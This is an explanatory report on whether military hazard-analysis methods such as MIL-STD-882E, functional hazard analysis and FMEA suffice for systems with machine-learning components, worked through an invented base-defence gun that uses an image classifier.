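# Hazard analysis of military systems that use machine learning: whether existing methods suffice and how to match their rigor to the risk

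## Military hazard analysis and what changes when a component is learned from data

Engineers use hazard analysis to identify the ways a system could cause unintended death, injury or damage, and to decide what to do about each. Armed forces apply it to the equipment they buy, ideally while the design can still change. In the United States the governing document is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E.

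In the standard, a mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. These distinctions are important for software because a software fault harms nobody by itself. It is a causal factor, and the analyst has to work out what condition it creates in the whole system.

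The first edition of MIL-STD-882 dates from July 1969, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Version D, a performance standard ("what, not how"; Walker, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2012), replaced the prescriptive version C in 2000, during a reform of defence purchasing. Version E brought back detailed task descriptions because government and industry had asked for them. It also added techniques for software and a task for functional hazard analysis. A contractor must perform the tasks only if the contract names them. If it names none, the only mandatory parts are the definitions and the general requirements, which include the eight-element process described below.

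### An invented example: a gun that defends a base against drones

The following system and its figures are invented to illustrate the process. A military base has a gun to shoot down small hostile drones. A radar follows each object in the air and produces a track, a running record of its position and speed. A camera turns towards the object, and an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) labels it as a drone or a friendly aircraft. The gun can fire automatically, or only after a human operator approves. It also has a guard, conventional software that blocks fire on any track inside a known flight corridor of friendly aircraft.

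The system processes 40 friendly tracks a day. In testing, the classifier mislabelled 1 of 2,000 friendly tracks as a drone. If that rate holds in service, it will mislabel 40 ÷ 2,000 = 0.02 friendly tracks a day, or about seven a year.

In the standard's terms, the wrong label is a causal factor, the hazard is that the gun treats a friendly aircraft as a target, and the mishap is that it shoots the aircraft down. How many of the seven errors a year would end in a mishap depends on the guard, the operator and the accuracy of the gun, none of which the classifier's test measured.

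### The eight elements

The Department of Defense divides the process into eight elements, typically done in order, and expects teams to repeat some of them.

1. Document the approach. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which outside requirements apply and how officials will accept risk. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a log that holds each hazard with its possible mishaps, risk assessments, countermeasures and current status.
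2. Identify the hazards. The team examines hardware, software, the interfaces between them and with people, the intended use and the surroundings. It draws on mishap records and on experience with similar systems.
3. Assess the risk. Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level.
4. Identify mitigation measures, and estimate how much each would reduce the risk.
5. Reduce the risk. The team chooses among the measures by cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and builds them in.
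6. Verify and validate. Analysis, tests, demonstrations or inspections have to show that each measure is in place and that it works.
7. Accept the risk. Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the official whom Pentagon acquisition rules name must formally accept what remains.
8. Manage the risk over the life of the system. Mishap reports and users' experience may reveal new hazards, or show that an old estimate was wrong. An official then has to accept the revised risk.

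In the fourth element, engineers must consider measures in a fixed order, from most to least effective. The first is to eliminate the hazard by choosing another design. For the base, that might mean a jammer in place of a gun, though jamming has hazards of its own. The second is to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe, for example by adding a mechanical stop that keeps the gun's aim below the height at which aircraft fly. The third is to add engineered features that interrupt the sequence of events, such as the corridor guard. Warning devices rank fourth. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and a programme should avoid relying on them alone for the two worst severity categories. Operator approval is hard to place in this order because the button that withholds fire is an engineered feature, but its value depends on a trained person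 following a procedure.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The standard has four severity categories. Any one of the outcomes in a row is enough to put a mishap in that category.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
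| 3 Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The same classifier error can cause mishaps in different severity categories. The mishap is Catastrophic if the gun shoots down a crewed helicopter, but Marginal if it shoots down a friendly uncrewed aircraft worth $300,000 over empty ground. An analyst therefore has to ask what kinds of friendly aircraft make up the 40 tracks a day, because the classifier's error rate does not show this.

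Probability has six levels, from A to F. The matrix below gives a risk level for each combination of probability and severity. The probability descriptions are for a single item, such as one gun; the standard has a parallel set for a whole fleet.

| Probability, over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent: likely to happen often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
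| B Probable: several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional: likely at some time | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable: so unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated: cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

If every mislabelled helicopter led to a shot and every shot hit, even a small share of seven errors a year would put the mishap at level A or B, and the risk would be High. If the guard and the operator made the mishap unlikely but still possible over the gun's life (level D), the risk would be Serious. At level E it would be Medium, the lowest risk level for a Catastrophic mishap unless the hazard is eliminated (level F). The standard does not allow doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment to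 be used to reach level F. Evidence for very small probabilities matters most for Catastrophic mishaps, because only in that column does moving from D to E change the risk level.

That evidence is hard to get. The standard describes level E as generally less than one in a million, and requires each programme to document the numerical definitions it uses. The mishap rate that level E allows depends heavily on the unit chosen. For a gun that meets 40 friendly tracks a day, one mishap in a million tracks would be one in about 68 years, and a hundred such guns would have more than one a year between them. But the table's wording refers to the life of an item. Over a 20-year life the gun would meet about 292,000 friendly tracks, so a one-in-a-million chance of a mishap in that life means roughly one mishap in 290 billion tracks. A test on 2,000 tracks is far too small to demonstrate either rate.

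The Department of Defense generally prefers numbers to verbal descriptions when "appropriate and representative" data are available. For a worn bearing or a corroded valve, engineers have long records from similar parts in similar service. It is much less clear which data would be representative for an image classifier, because of how engineers build one.

### What a learned component is

In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, whereas engineers fit the behaviour of a learned component to data by machine learning. To build the gun's classifier, they would collect many thousands of images of drones and friendly aircraft, and people would label each one. The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs the images through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and changes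 the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This measure of error is called the training objective. Engineers then test the finished classifier on images that they kept out of training. The figure of 1 in 2,000 comes from a test of this kind.

MIL-STD-882E already covers learned components. Its definition of software includes computer data as well as instructions, and a classifier's parameters are data that the computer needs to do its work. The standard's extra procedure for software, which sets the depth of analysis by severity and by how much control the software has, therefore applies too. Three properties of learned components make that analysis difficult to carry out.

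One is the lack of a complete written specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, explain this as a contrast between deductive and inductive specifications. A deductive specification states in advance how the software should behave, either by giving the correct output for each input or by setting rules the program must follow. Verification compares the system with the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what stakeholders want. The corridor guard has a deductive specification, consisting of a list of corridors and the rule that the gun must not fire at a track inside one. A tester can therefore work out the correct answer for any position in the sky.

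The classifier has no such document, because nobody can write down what a friendly aircraft looks like from every angle and in every light. That is much of the reason for using machine learning. The classifier's specification is inductive, consisting of the choice of training data and training objective. Kroll and Berzins ask what one would verify a system against without an explicit specification. Engineers can write a partial requirement, for instance that the classifier must mislabel no more than 1 in 10,000 friendly tracks, but this limits only how often it errs, not which aircraft it gets wrong. The training objective is no better as a substitute. If it counts all wrong labels equally, it penalizes missing a drone no less than wrongly marking a helicopter for destruction.

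Kroll and Berzins point out that conventional software also contains assumptions about the world, in its requirements and in the choice of acceptance tests. The guard could pass every verification test and still be dangerous because its corridor map is a month old. But a reviewer can find the map, read it and ask when someone last updated it, whereas the classifier's corresponding assumptions are spread over thousands of images.

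Reviewers also cannot determine the classifier's behaviour by reading its code. Software safety work often includes a close reading of the source code, in which a reviewer follows each branch and asks what it would do. The code of an image classifier is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and it would look the same if the classifier had been trained to recognise different objects. The classifier distinguishes a drone from a helicopter through the values of its parameters. A modern image classifier has millions of parameters, and no single value has a meaning that a reviewer could check against a requirement. Kroll and Berzins propose a partial solution, in which engineers set bounds on what the component may do and show that anything within those bounds is safe, whatever the component has learned. The guard is a simple example. Kroll and Berzins add that such a claim still depends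 on assumptions that are difficult to validate and that may stop being true.

The remaining property is that errors depend on the data and on the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work: weather, terrain, targets, bystanders. A learned component does not have one error rate. It has a rate for each condition, and the figure from a test is an average:

overall error rate = (share of tracks in condition 1 × error rate in condition 1) + (share in condition 2 × error rate in condition 2) + …

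Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 test tracks were in daylight, where the classifier made no errors, and 100 were at dusk, where it made its one error. At face value, the error rate is zero by day and 1 in 100 at dusk, though one error is far too few to establish either rate. If the gun were at a base where half of the friendly aircraft, 20 a day, return at dusk, the same classifier would mislabel 20 × 1/100 = 0.2 friendly tracks a day, or one every five days instead of one every 50.

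Distribution shift is the difference between the data a component was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. In the dusk example, only the share of each condition changes. A shift can also introduce a condition for which no error rate exists, such as a new type of friendly aircraft or the first snow. It may happen slowly, as the traffic around a base changes over the years, and analysts then have to judge how long the test results remain valid. An enemy can also cause a shift by giving a drone the outline of a friendly aircraft.

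Kroll and Berzins conclude that performance in real use is "necessarily lower" than laboratory estimates, because any data set is a finite representation of an unbounded world. This is a sensible working assumption for safety, but too strong as a law, since conditions at a base with clear skies and little traffic could be easier than those in the test. A programme that claims service will be as easy as the test should have to provide evidence for it.

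Many causes of such errors arise before the component runs. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, reproduces a list by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School that includes biased or incomplete training data, missing rare cases, wrong labels and poor collection methods. Because these mistakes occur while data is being gathered and described, a safety engineer who joins when the software is ready for review is too late to see most of them happen.

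### Where the standard stands

The 2012 text contains no guidance on artificial intelligence or machine learning, as Green told a defence industry conference in October 2023. The Air Force, which maintains the standard, had known of the gap since at least January 2021, when its Materiel Command drafted a version F. The draft's cover letter, which Green quotes, described guidance on these subjects as "woefully lacking". The draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors, but a criticality matrix and index for AI were still unfinished.

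A classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image, but analysts lack a way to predict that output for images nobody has tried. The cover letter was therefore only partly right to attribute the problem to software no longer being deterministic.

The draft did not become the next edition. In September 2021 the Pentagon chartered a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the group identified 31 possible replacements and found one worth a full evaluation, an SAE International standard called GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and too little guidance on analysing hardware, software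 and people.

The Pentagon issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023 because a departmental plan for reducing civilian harm required the standard to cover design features that serve that aim, such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. Hales lists the edits, and none of them concerns AI. Change 1 adds a definition of civilian harm, which *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reproduces. The definition covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects during hostilities. It also includes, as far as practicable, other effects on the services and systems that civilian life depends on. Change 1 also lists civilian harm requirements among those that a programme must identify at the start and pass on to its suppliers.

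For the gun, this is a modest addition, because an unintended civilian death was already a mishap under the 2012 text and the team already had to consider effects on the public. It gives the team a firmer reason to ask early where the shells will land, and perhaps to specify shells that self-destruct in the air.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), who work in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group's technical members had found and prioritized 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. They do not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern machine learning. Some probably do, because the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has a place in the group, and Green's account of possible updates, as of August 2023, included tasks for AI software and a plan for managing safety data.

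The 2024 plan was to revise the standard in steps. If the working group recommended keeping the standard and the Defense Standardization Council approved, the Air Force would prepare version F, and the content of version G would follow. As of June 2026, GlobalSpec still listed Change 1 as the latest edition, with no version F in the document history. The Department of Defense's undated web page *System Safety Engineering* describes the group as updating the standard and gives AI as one reason the discipline has to develop.

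Programmes cannot wait for the new version, because the Department of Defense directive that governs weapons of this kind, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, calls for system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E. A team designing the gun in mid-2026 would have had to assess its classifier with severity categories, probability levels and task descriptions from 2012.

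## Listing the hazards and finding which functions depend on machine learning

The team designing the gun would begin with three analyses, each a separate task in MIL-STD-882E. The preliminary hazard list is a first inventory of what could go wrong. In the preliminary hazard analysis, the team assesses the risk of each hazard on the list and adds possible countermeasures. In the functional hazard analysis (FHA), the team examines the system function by function and identifies which dangerous functions depend on machine learning.

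### The preliminary hazard list and preliminary hazard analysis

The Department of Defense wants the list of hazards soon after a programme starts to compare possible solutions. The contractor searches the records of similar and older systems, including mishap reports, hazard logs, test documents and earlier safety analyses. Each entry needs at least a short description of the hazard and its causal factors.

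The team could identify many of the hazards from recoil, ammunition and moving barrels by studying older air defence guns. Earlier systems would help less with the classifier, because another classifier's record shows what kinds of mistake are possible but not which ones this classifier will make.

For the preliminary hazard analysis, the team examines how explosives, interfaces, the operating environment, procedures, human error, software and other sources could contribute to mishaps. The standard's software examples are commands that are unintended, missing, badly timed or of the wrong magnitude. The team then assigns each hazard an initial severity category and probability level, and identifies possible mitigation measures.

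*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed services' Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, gives more detailed instructions. It recommends working from the top down. In its example, the hazard is the loss of an aircraft engine, and the paths to it include a bird strike, a loss of fuel and a failure of the engine control. The analyst then traces each path down to causes in hardware, software and human error. For the hazard that the gun treats a friendly aircraft as a target, the paths would include a wrong label from the classifier, a radar that confuses two tracks and an out-of-date corridor map.

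The first risk assessment counts a countermeasure only if there is evidence that it is in the design and works. The helicopter entry would therefore start at High, even though the team already plans to have a guard and an operator.

One part of this guidance fits learned components badly. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities consider it unnecessary to give a software cause a probability, because in their view software has none. That is reasonable for a logic fault, which a given input either triggers or does not, but a classifier has an error rate, though only for stated conditions. The team could record the rate and its conditions beside the cause, such as "1 in 2,000, mostly in daylight", so that nobody later mistakes the figure for a fixed property of the gun.

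### Intended harm and mishaps

Weapons are meant to destroy things, so the team needs a rule for telling intended effects from mishaps. The definition of a mishap in MIL-STD-882E includes the word "unintentional", so shooting down a hostile drone is not a mishap, even though it damages property.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the team has to decide whose intention counts. Suppose the classifier labels a helicopter as a drone and the gun fires, killing the crew. No component has broken, and the gun has fired at a track labelled as a drone, as designed. If the team defined the intended target as any track with that label, the deaths would not count as a mishap. The definition therefore has to refer to what the commander wants destroyed, not to anything the software computes.

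Under that definition, several different events are mishaps. The gun may fire without authorisation, for example while the crew is loading. It may fire on command at a friendly or civilian aircraft. It may hit the right drone while some of its shells fall on a patrol. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) describes another case, in which an unmanned system delivers a weapon to a target that is no longer hostile, where a person might have noticed the change. The gun might do this by firing at an enemy drone that friendly forces have taken over and are trying to land intact.

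The same condition can also be safe at one time and hazardous at another. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the current mode and environment. An armed weapon is unsafe during transport but safe, "except to the enemy", while engaging a target. Each entry in the hazard log therefore needs to state the mode it applies to.

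It is unclear whether the standard counts civilian deaths that a commander foresees but does not want as mishaps. Its definition of a mishap expressly includes environmental damage from planned events but has no matching clause for harm to people. The definition of civilian harm in Change 1, which Hales quotes, does not depend on intention. A cautious team would log foreseeable harm to people under the line of fire and let the responsible official decide whether to accept it.

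The team also has to decide whether to log a missed drone as a hazard, since the enemy causes the resulting deaths. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management Aids* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project on air and missile defence at the Naval Postgraduate School, has two hazard trees for a ship defending itself. One covers an attack on non-hostiles, the other covers an incoming hostile attack, and both are linked to training data. Including both kinds of error is the better choice for the gun. Engineers can raise the level of evidence required for a classifier to output "drone", which protects helicopters but lets more drones through. If the log contained only the danger to helicopters, a change that made the base less safe could look like pure risk reduction.

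### Hazards that recur in unmanned systems

The 2007 guide lists nine top-level mishaps for unmanned systems. The 2021 edition lists five: abnormal operation or degraded performance, inadvertent firing, fire at unintended targets, damage to the system from its own weapon, and vehicle collision. The four it dropped, which include personnel injury and equipment damage, were outcomes that any of the remaining five could cause.

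Both editions also list more specific concerns that the gun's team could use as a checklist, including lost communications, uncertainty about whether the system is in a safe state, unexpected behaviour by people near it, and erroneous target discrimination. In 2021 the Department of Defense added four concerns about autonomy. The system might behave inappropriately because real mission data differ from its training data (distribution shift), carry out an order in an illegal or unethical way, obey an unauthorised party, or act on criteria it has derived itself.

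The rest of the guide's main text centres on 36 precepts, general principles for managing, operating and designing unmanned systems. A programme may depart from them, but it should document why, and the official who accepts risk should review any resulting risk. Several apply directly to the gun. Crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible, and everyone should treat the system as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe. Newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The gun's classifier does not learn in service, but the same precaution makes sense whenever engineers retrain it.

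The guide also introduces the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point where an operator or conventional software can review what the autonomous software plans to do and stop it. The corridor guard is an example.

One precept limits autonomous engagement to targets that an authorised human has defined in advance. It is easy to mark this precept as met too quickly, because the commander defines only the class of targets, "hostile drones", and the classifier determines which objects belong to it.

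### The functional hazard analysis

The team can do the FHA alongside the preliminary hazard analysis. They need the design, specifications and severity definitions, and they produce a list of the functions that affect safety and the software that performs each one. Under the guideline SAE ARP 4761, civil aviation engineers use the same name for a different analysis whose main purpose is to discover hazards, so a contract should specify which analysis is required.

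The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities describe the military version in detail. Its main steps are as follows.

1. The team divides the system into parts and lists every function. It compares the documented functions with what the system can actually do, because bought-in components may have undocumented ones.
2. For each function, it considers four scenarios: the function is unavailable, malfunctions, happens out of sequence or happens at the wrong time.
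3. It writes down the consequence and severity of each failure. The function takes the worst severity found. A Catastrophic or Critical result makes it safety-critical, and a Marginal or Negligible one makes it safety-related.
4. It locates each of these functions in the software design, and uses the severity and the software's control over the hazard to set how much analysis and testing the function needs.
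5. It writes requirements to prevent or contain each failure.

The comparison in the first step is especially useful for a learned component. The gun's classifier is meant to distinguish drones from friendly aircraft, but it labels anything the camera points at, including geese, kites and paragliders, as one or the other.

Three rows for this function might look like this:

| Failure of "label the object" | Consequence if nothing intervenes | Severity | Possible requirement |
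|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label: a friendly helicopter is labelled "drone" | The gun shoots down the helicopter | Catastrophic | Block fire at any track too large or too fast to be a small drone |
| Late label: the label "drone" arrives 4 seconds late for a drone flying at 30 metres a second | The gun engages the drone 120 metres closer in, over the barracks, and falling shells kill soldiers | Catastrophic | Discard old labels; block fire over occupied buildings |
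| Label outside the operating domain: a paraglider, absent from the training images, is labelled "drone" | The gun kills a civilian | Catastrophic | Switch off automatic fire when civilians may be in the air |

The first row is enough to classify the function as safety-critical, but the other two are still worth writing because they need different countermeasures. A more accurate classifier would not fix the late label. It might also still mislabel the paraglider if the engineers measured its accuracy only on drones and aircraft. Adding a third label, "unknown", would help only if tests showed that the classifier gives it to unfamiliar objects.

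The paraglider row fits under "malfunctions", one of the four scenarios, because that scenario includes unexpected results. But nothing in the format prompts an analyst to think of objects that the designers left out. A team whose system has a learned component should add that prompt.

### The Navy's test of the FHA

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the US Navy's weapons safety office, funded research into how well these analyses work for learned functions. For *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) and their coauthor Loren Edwards invented a system to try the analyses on, basing its technology on existing naval research.

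Two identical robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks, then walk to a single recipient and hand over two packages at the same time. The packages are hazardous and valuable, and giving one to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. The setting includes rain, traffic, other robots, thieves and passers-by who resemble the recipient in profile. The robots use satellite navigation for most of the route and an image-based "seeker" for the last part. This design looks much like a pair of guided weapons, though the study describes it only as a delivery system.

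Both the mission planner and the robots use machine learning. In the planner, two simple classifiers choose a statistical model of the situation from a library, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) fills in missing data. The planner then selects robots and routes with the help of an optimisation program and a search for the best result under worst-case conditions. On each robot, one neural network controls walking, and another, trained largely on synthetic images, recognises the recipient and steers the final approach. The robots coordinate with each other through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, with updates in real time. If those updates change what a robot has learned, they would conflict with the precept on validating new behaviour before use.

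An FHA can show that an apparent performance problem, such as a synchronisation error, can cause a Catastrophic mishap. The recipient will not wait for a second package, so a robot that arrives late may give its package to someone else.

To decide which functions need special attention, Nagy and Sivapragasam propose an "AI Type" score based on two questions:

- Did the developers build the algorithm from approximations, such as simulations or synthetic data, and not from an equation that accurately represents the physics?
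- Did they build it from a sample that is only part of the population it will meet?

A function that meets either criterion scores at least 1 and counts as an AI Type. The gun's classifier qualifies because its training images are a sample of all possible views of aircraft. The corridor guard meets neither criterion, so it scores 0.

The score is very broad. Nagy and Sivapragasam's most basic example of machine learning is a regression line, a straight line fitted to points on a graph, and it would qualify. So would a table of aiming corrections that engineers fitted to a few hundred test shots. A reviewer can plot such a table and check every value in it, which is impossible for an image classifier, so a reviewer cannot use the score to tell which functions will be hard to analyse. The score is still useful as a first filter, since including too much only adds some questions, and it may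 catch fitted functions that nobody on the team thinks of as AI.

The study then adds three columns to the FHA, one for each of these recommendations:

- **Record the type.** The team writes down the score and the algorithm. For a deep neural network, it also asks whether there is enough training data and whether anyone considered a simpler method.
- **Justify the use of machine learning.** The team asks whether conventional code could do the job, perhaps for part of the population. For the gun, a rule on size and speed could remove large aircraft before the classifier sees them.
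- **Justify the autonomy.** The team documents whether a person or conventional technology could check the output. If not, it has to describe the function's weaknesses, the source and quality of the training data, and any independent review of the data and the success rate.

This screening saves a lot of work. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a companion paper that uses the same robots, multiplies 31 root causes of AI failure by at least 15 weapon functions to get 465 combinations to assess. But it names only navigation, target recognition and obstacle avoidance as functions that machine learning could support, so screening would leave 93 combinations (31 × 3). The gun has one learned function, so it would have 31 combinations.

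### What the FHA leaves out

The study found no gap in the FHA's ability to identify a function's safety significance, on the grounds that severity, control category and criticality index stay the same whether or not the function uses machine learning. It did find a gap later in the process, because the code-level tasks required for the most critical software probably can't be done on a learned function.

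The reasoning about severity is sound, because a helicopter crew dies whether a neural network or a handwritten rule misidentified the aircraft. But the evidence for the finding is thin. Three engineers analysed a fictional system still under development, and they had no second team's results or record of real mishaps to compare theirs with.

The finding is also narrow, because an FHA shows what a wrong label would do but not which images will produce one. "Friendly helicopter labelled as drone" is the same row whether the error happens every evening at dusk or only in snow. An analyst can trace a corridor guard row to the code to find which inputs cause the failure, but for the classifier the team has to test under each condition, so it must first know what the conditions are.

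### Describing the operating domain

A loose description of the operating domain hides hazards before any analysis starts. If the gun's specification says only that it will engage "enemy drones near a base with friendly aircraft, in all weather", every phrase leaves something out:

| Loose wording | What the team finds when it asks | Hazard that appears |
|---|---|---|
| "Enemy drones" | The enemy can change a drone's outline | A hostile drone passes as friendly |
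| "Near a base" | A village lies under the western line of fire | Shells fall on civilians |
| "Friendly aircraft" | Friendly forces fly the same commercial drone as the enemy | The gun shoots down a friendly drone that looks exactly like a target |
| "All weather" | Snow covers the ground for three months, but the test images contain none | The error rate against a white background is unknown |

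No amount of training on images would remove the third hazard, because the two drones look identical. The team would need another source of information, such as a radio signal that identifies friendly drones.

The chance that a classifier has picked the wrong target also depends on how many of each kind of object are in the area. Nagy and Miller imagine a classifier that has to tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. A 10% likelihood that the weapon's target will be a church or hospital does not follow from 90% accuracy, as they assume. Suppose an area contains 99 steeples and towers and one launcher, and the classifier is wrong about 10% of each. On average it will label 9.9 buildings and 0.9 launchers as launchers, so 9.9 ÷ 10.8, or about 92%, of its "launcher" labels will be wrong. With one building and one launcher, the figure would be 10%.

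A poor description can undermine the one thing the FHA does well. A team that believed all friendly aircraft at the base were uncrewed, at $300,000 each, would rate the severity of the wrong label as Marginal. If it also overlooked paragliders and the people on the ground, it could class the whole function as safety-related and do much less work on it. The description can also go out of date. If a supply helicopter starts visiting the base in the gun's second year, the severity of the wrong label rises from Marginal to Catastrophic without any change to the software.

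## Failure modes and effects analysis of a machine-learning component

The gun's team knows from the functional hazard analysis that a wrong label could kill a helicopter crew. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst takes one component at a time, lists the ways it can fail and follows each failure up to its effect on the whole system.

The method began in the US military. The UK Ministry of Defence's online guide *FMEA/FMECA* dates it to a procedure of November 1949 and adds that NASA used it during the Apollo programme. The best-known later version is the US Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1629A, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). Standards.ie's catalogue page *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980) lists the standard as withdrawn, but the British guide still bases its sample worksheet on it. The standard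 excludes software.

### How an analyst fills in the worksheet

The Department of Defense sets out the work in roughly this order:

1. Define the system and state what counts as a failure of each part, with limits on its performance.
2. Draw diagrams that show how the parts depend on each other.
3. List the failure modes of each part. The standard has seven prompts: the part operates too early, fails to start on time, works intermittently, fails to stop on time, loses its output, gives a degraded output, or fails in some other way peculiar to the system.
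4. For each mode, write down the probable causes and the effects on the part, on the next level up and on the whole system.
5. Assign a severity category from the worst potential consequence.
6. Record how the crew would detect the failure, and which design features or actions would compensate for it.
7. Propose corrections, and list the problems that no design change could remove.

A second stage, criticality analysis, ranks the failure modes. Where engineers have failure data, they calculate a criticality number for each mode:

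criticality = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the failure rate of the part, α is the share of its failures that take this form, β is the probability that such a failure leads to the stated loss, and t is the operating time. Suppose the power supply of the gun's camera fails 10 times per million hours, and 40% of those failures give a low voltage and a dim picture. If the analyst judges that 5% of these would lead to a shot at a friendly aircraft, the criticality over 1,000 hours is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.0002. Analysts calculate the number separately for each severity category so that frequent minor failures don't rank above rare catastrophic ones.

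### The risk priority number

Many civil users instead score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice). They then rank failures by the product of the three scores, called the risk priority number (RPN).

Multiplying the scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) has no mathematical basis. The scores are ordinal, which means they rank failures without measuring the distance between ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe the consequences in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and 24 different combinations of scores give an RPN of 60. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has an RPN of 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. If severity rises by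 one point, the first RPN becomes 256 and the second 216.

The RPN could rank the gun's hazards in the wrong order. A sticking lens wiper with scores of 4, 7 and 5 would get 140, while a helicopter labelled as a drone, with scores of 10, 2 and 6, would get 120. The detection score is also a problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) asks whether a hazard's risk is any less severe just because someone can detect it. If the team added an alarm and cut the helicopter's detection score from 6 to 3, the RPN would halve to 60, even if the alarm sounded only a second before the shot.

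Practitioners still use the risk priority number despite knowing about these defects. It was the dominant scoring method in the 62 studies covered by the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare safety checks in proton therapy, and discussed in an appendix how it does arithmetic on ordinal scores and distorts priorities. A military programme has little reason to use it, because MIL-STD-882E already provides a matrix that combines severity and probability without multiplying scores.

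The entries in the worksheet can also be wrong. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics and compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams' probability scores had little relation to how often incidents were reported. The sample is small and staff do not report every incident, so the records may account for part of the mismatch in frequency. These limitations do not so easily explain why the teams failed to list omitted doses, and that failure suggests that an FMEA of a classifier should start from its recorded errors as well as from a meeting of experts.

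### One failure mode or many

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires analyses such as FMEA to trace how faults lead to harmful failures. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, concluded that failure analysis is no different for a learned component and that the existing recommendations apply, although engineers need new tools to find the faults. Some faults, which lie inside a component or its development, are specific to machine learning, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network layout. The paper argued that such a fault can only raise the error rate, so the resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input, as are most failures of ordinary software.

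This argument holds for the effects and severity columns. If the gun fires at a helicopter, the effect is the same whatever went wrong inside the classifier. The argument also supports the advice in the textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* to treat a model as an unreliable component that may err "for unknown reasons at unknown times", and to design the rest of the system so that the model's errors do no harm. The corridor guard already works this way.

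The argument is much weaker for the other columns. A row that reads "wrong label for some image" does not help the team decide which images to collect or when to switch off automatic fire. The seven prompts in MIL-STD-1629A add little. An analyst using them would think of a program that crashes or a label that arrives late, but could list a confident wrong label delivered on time only under "degraded output" or "other".

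Salay's later work divides errors more finely. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes CFMEA, a version of FMEA for classifiers that Salay and others developed to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. *The missing link* (2021), which Salay also worked on, analyzes errors as patterns of misperceptions. Failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one may be harmless. The gun's classifier needs a similar distinction, because a mislabelled helicopter beyond the gun's range is in no immediate danger.

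The occurrence column poses a different problem, because there is no catalogue of failure rates for classifiers. For the power supply, an engineer could look up λ in MIL-HDBK-217, a Pentagon handbook of failure rates for electronic parts, and adjust it for heat or vibration. A similar catalogue for classifiers could hardly exist because, as Salay and colleagues point out, training can give a different result even when the training set stays the same. Operating hours are also the wrong measure, since a classifier's errors depend on the kind of image it receives, not on wear. A second copy would make the same mistake on the same image, so the duplication that protects against a failed power supply would not help.

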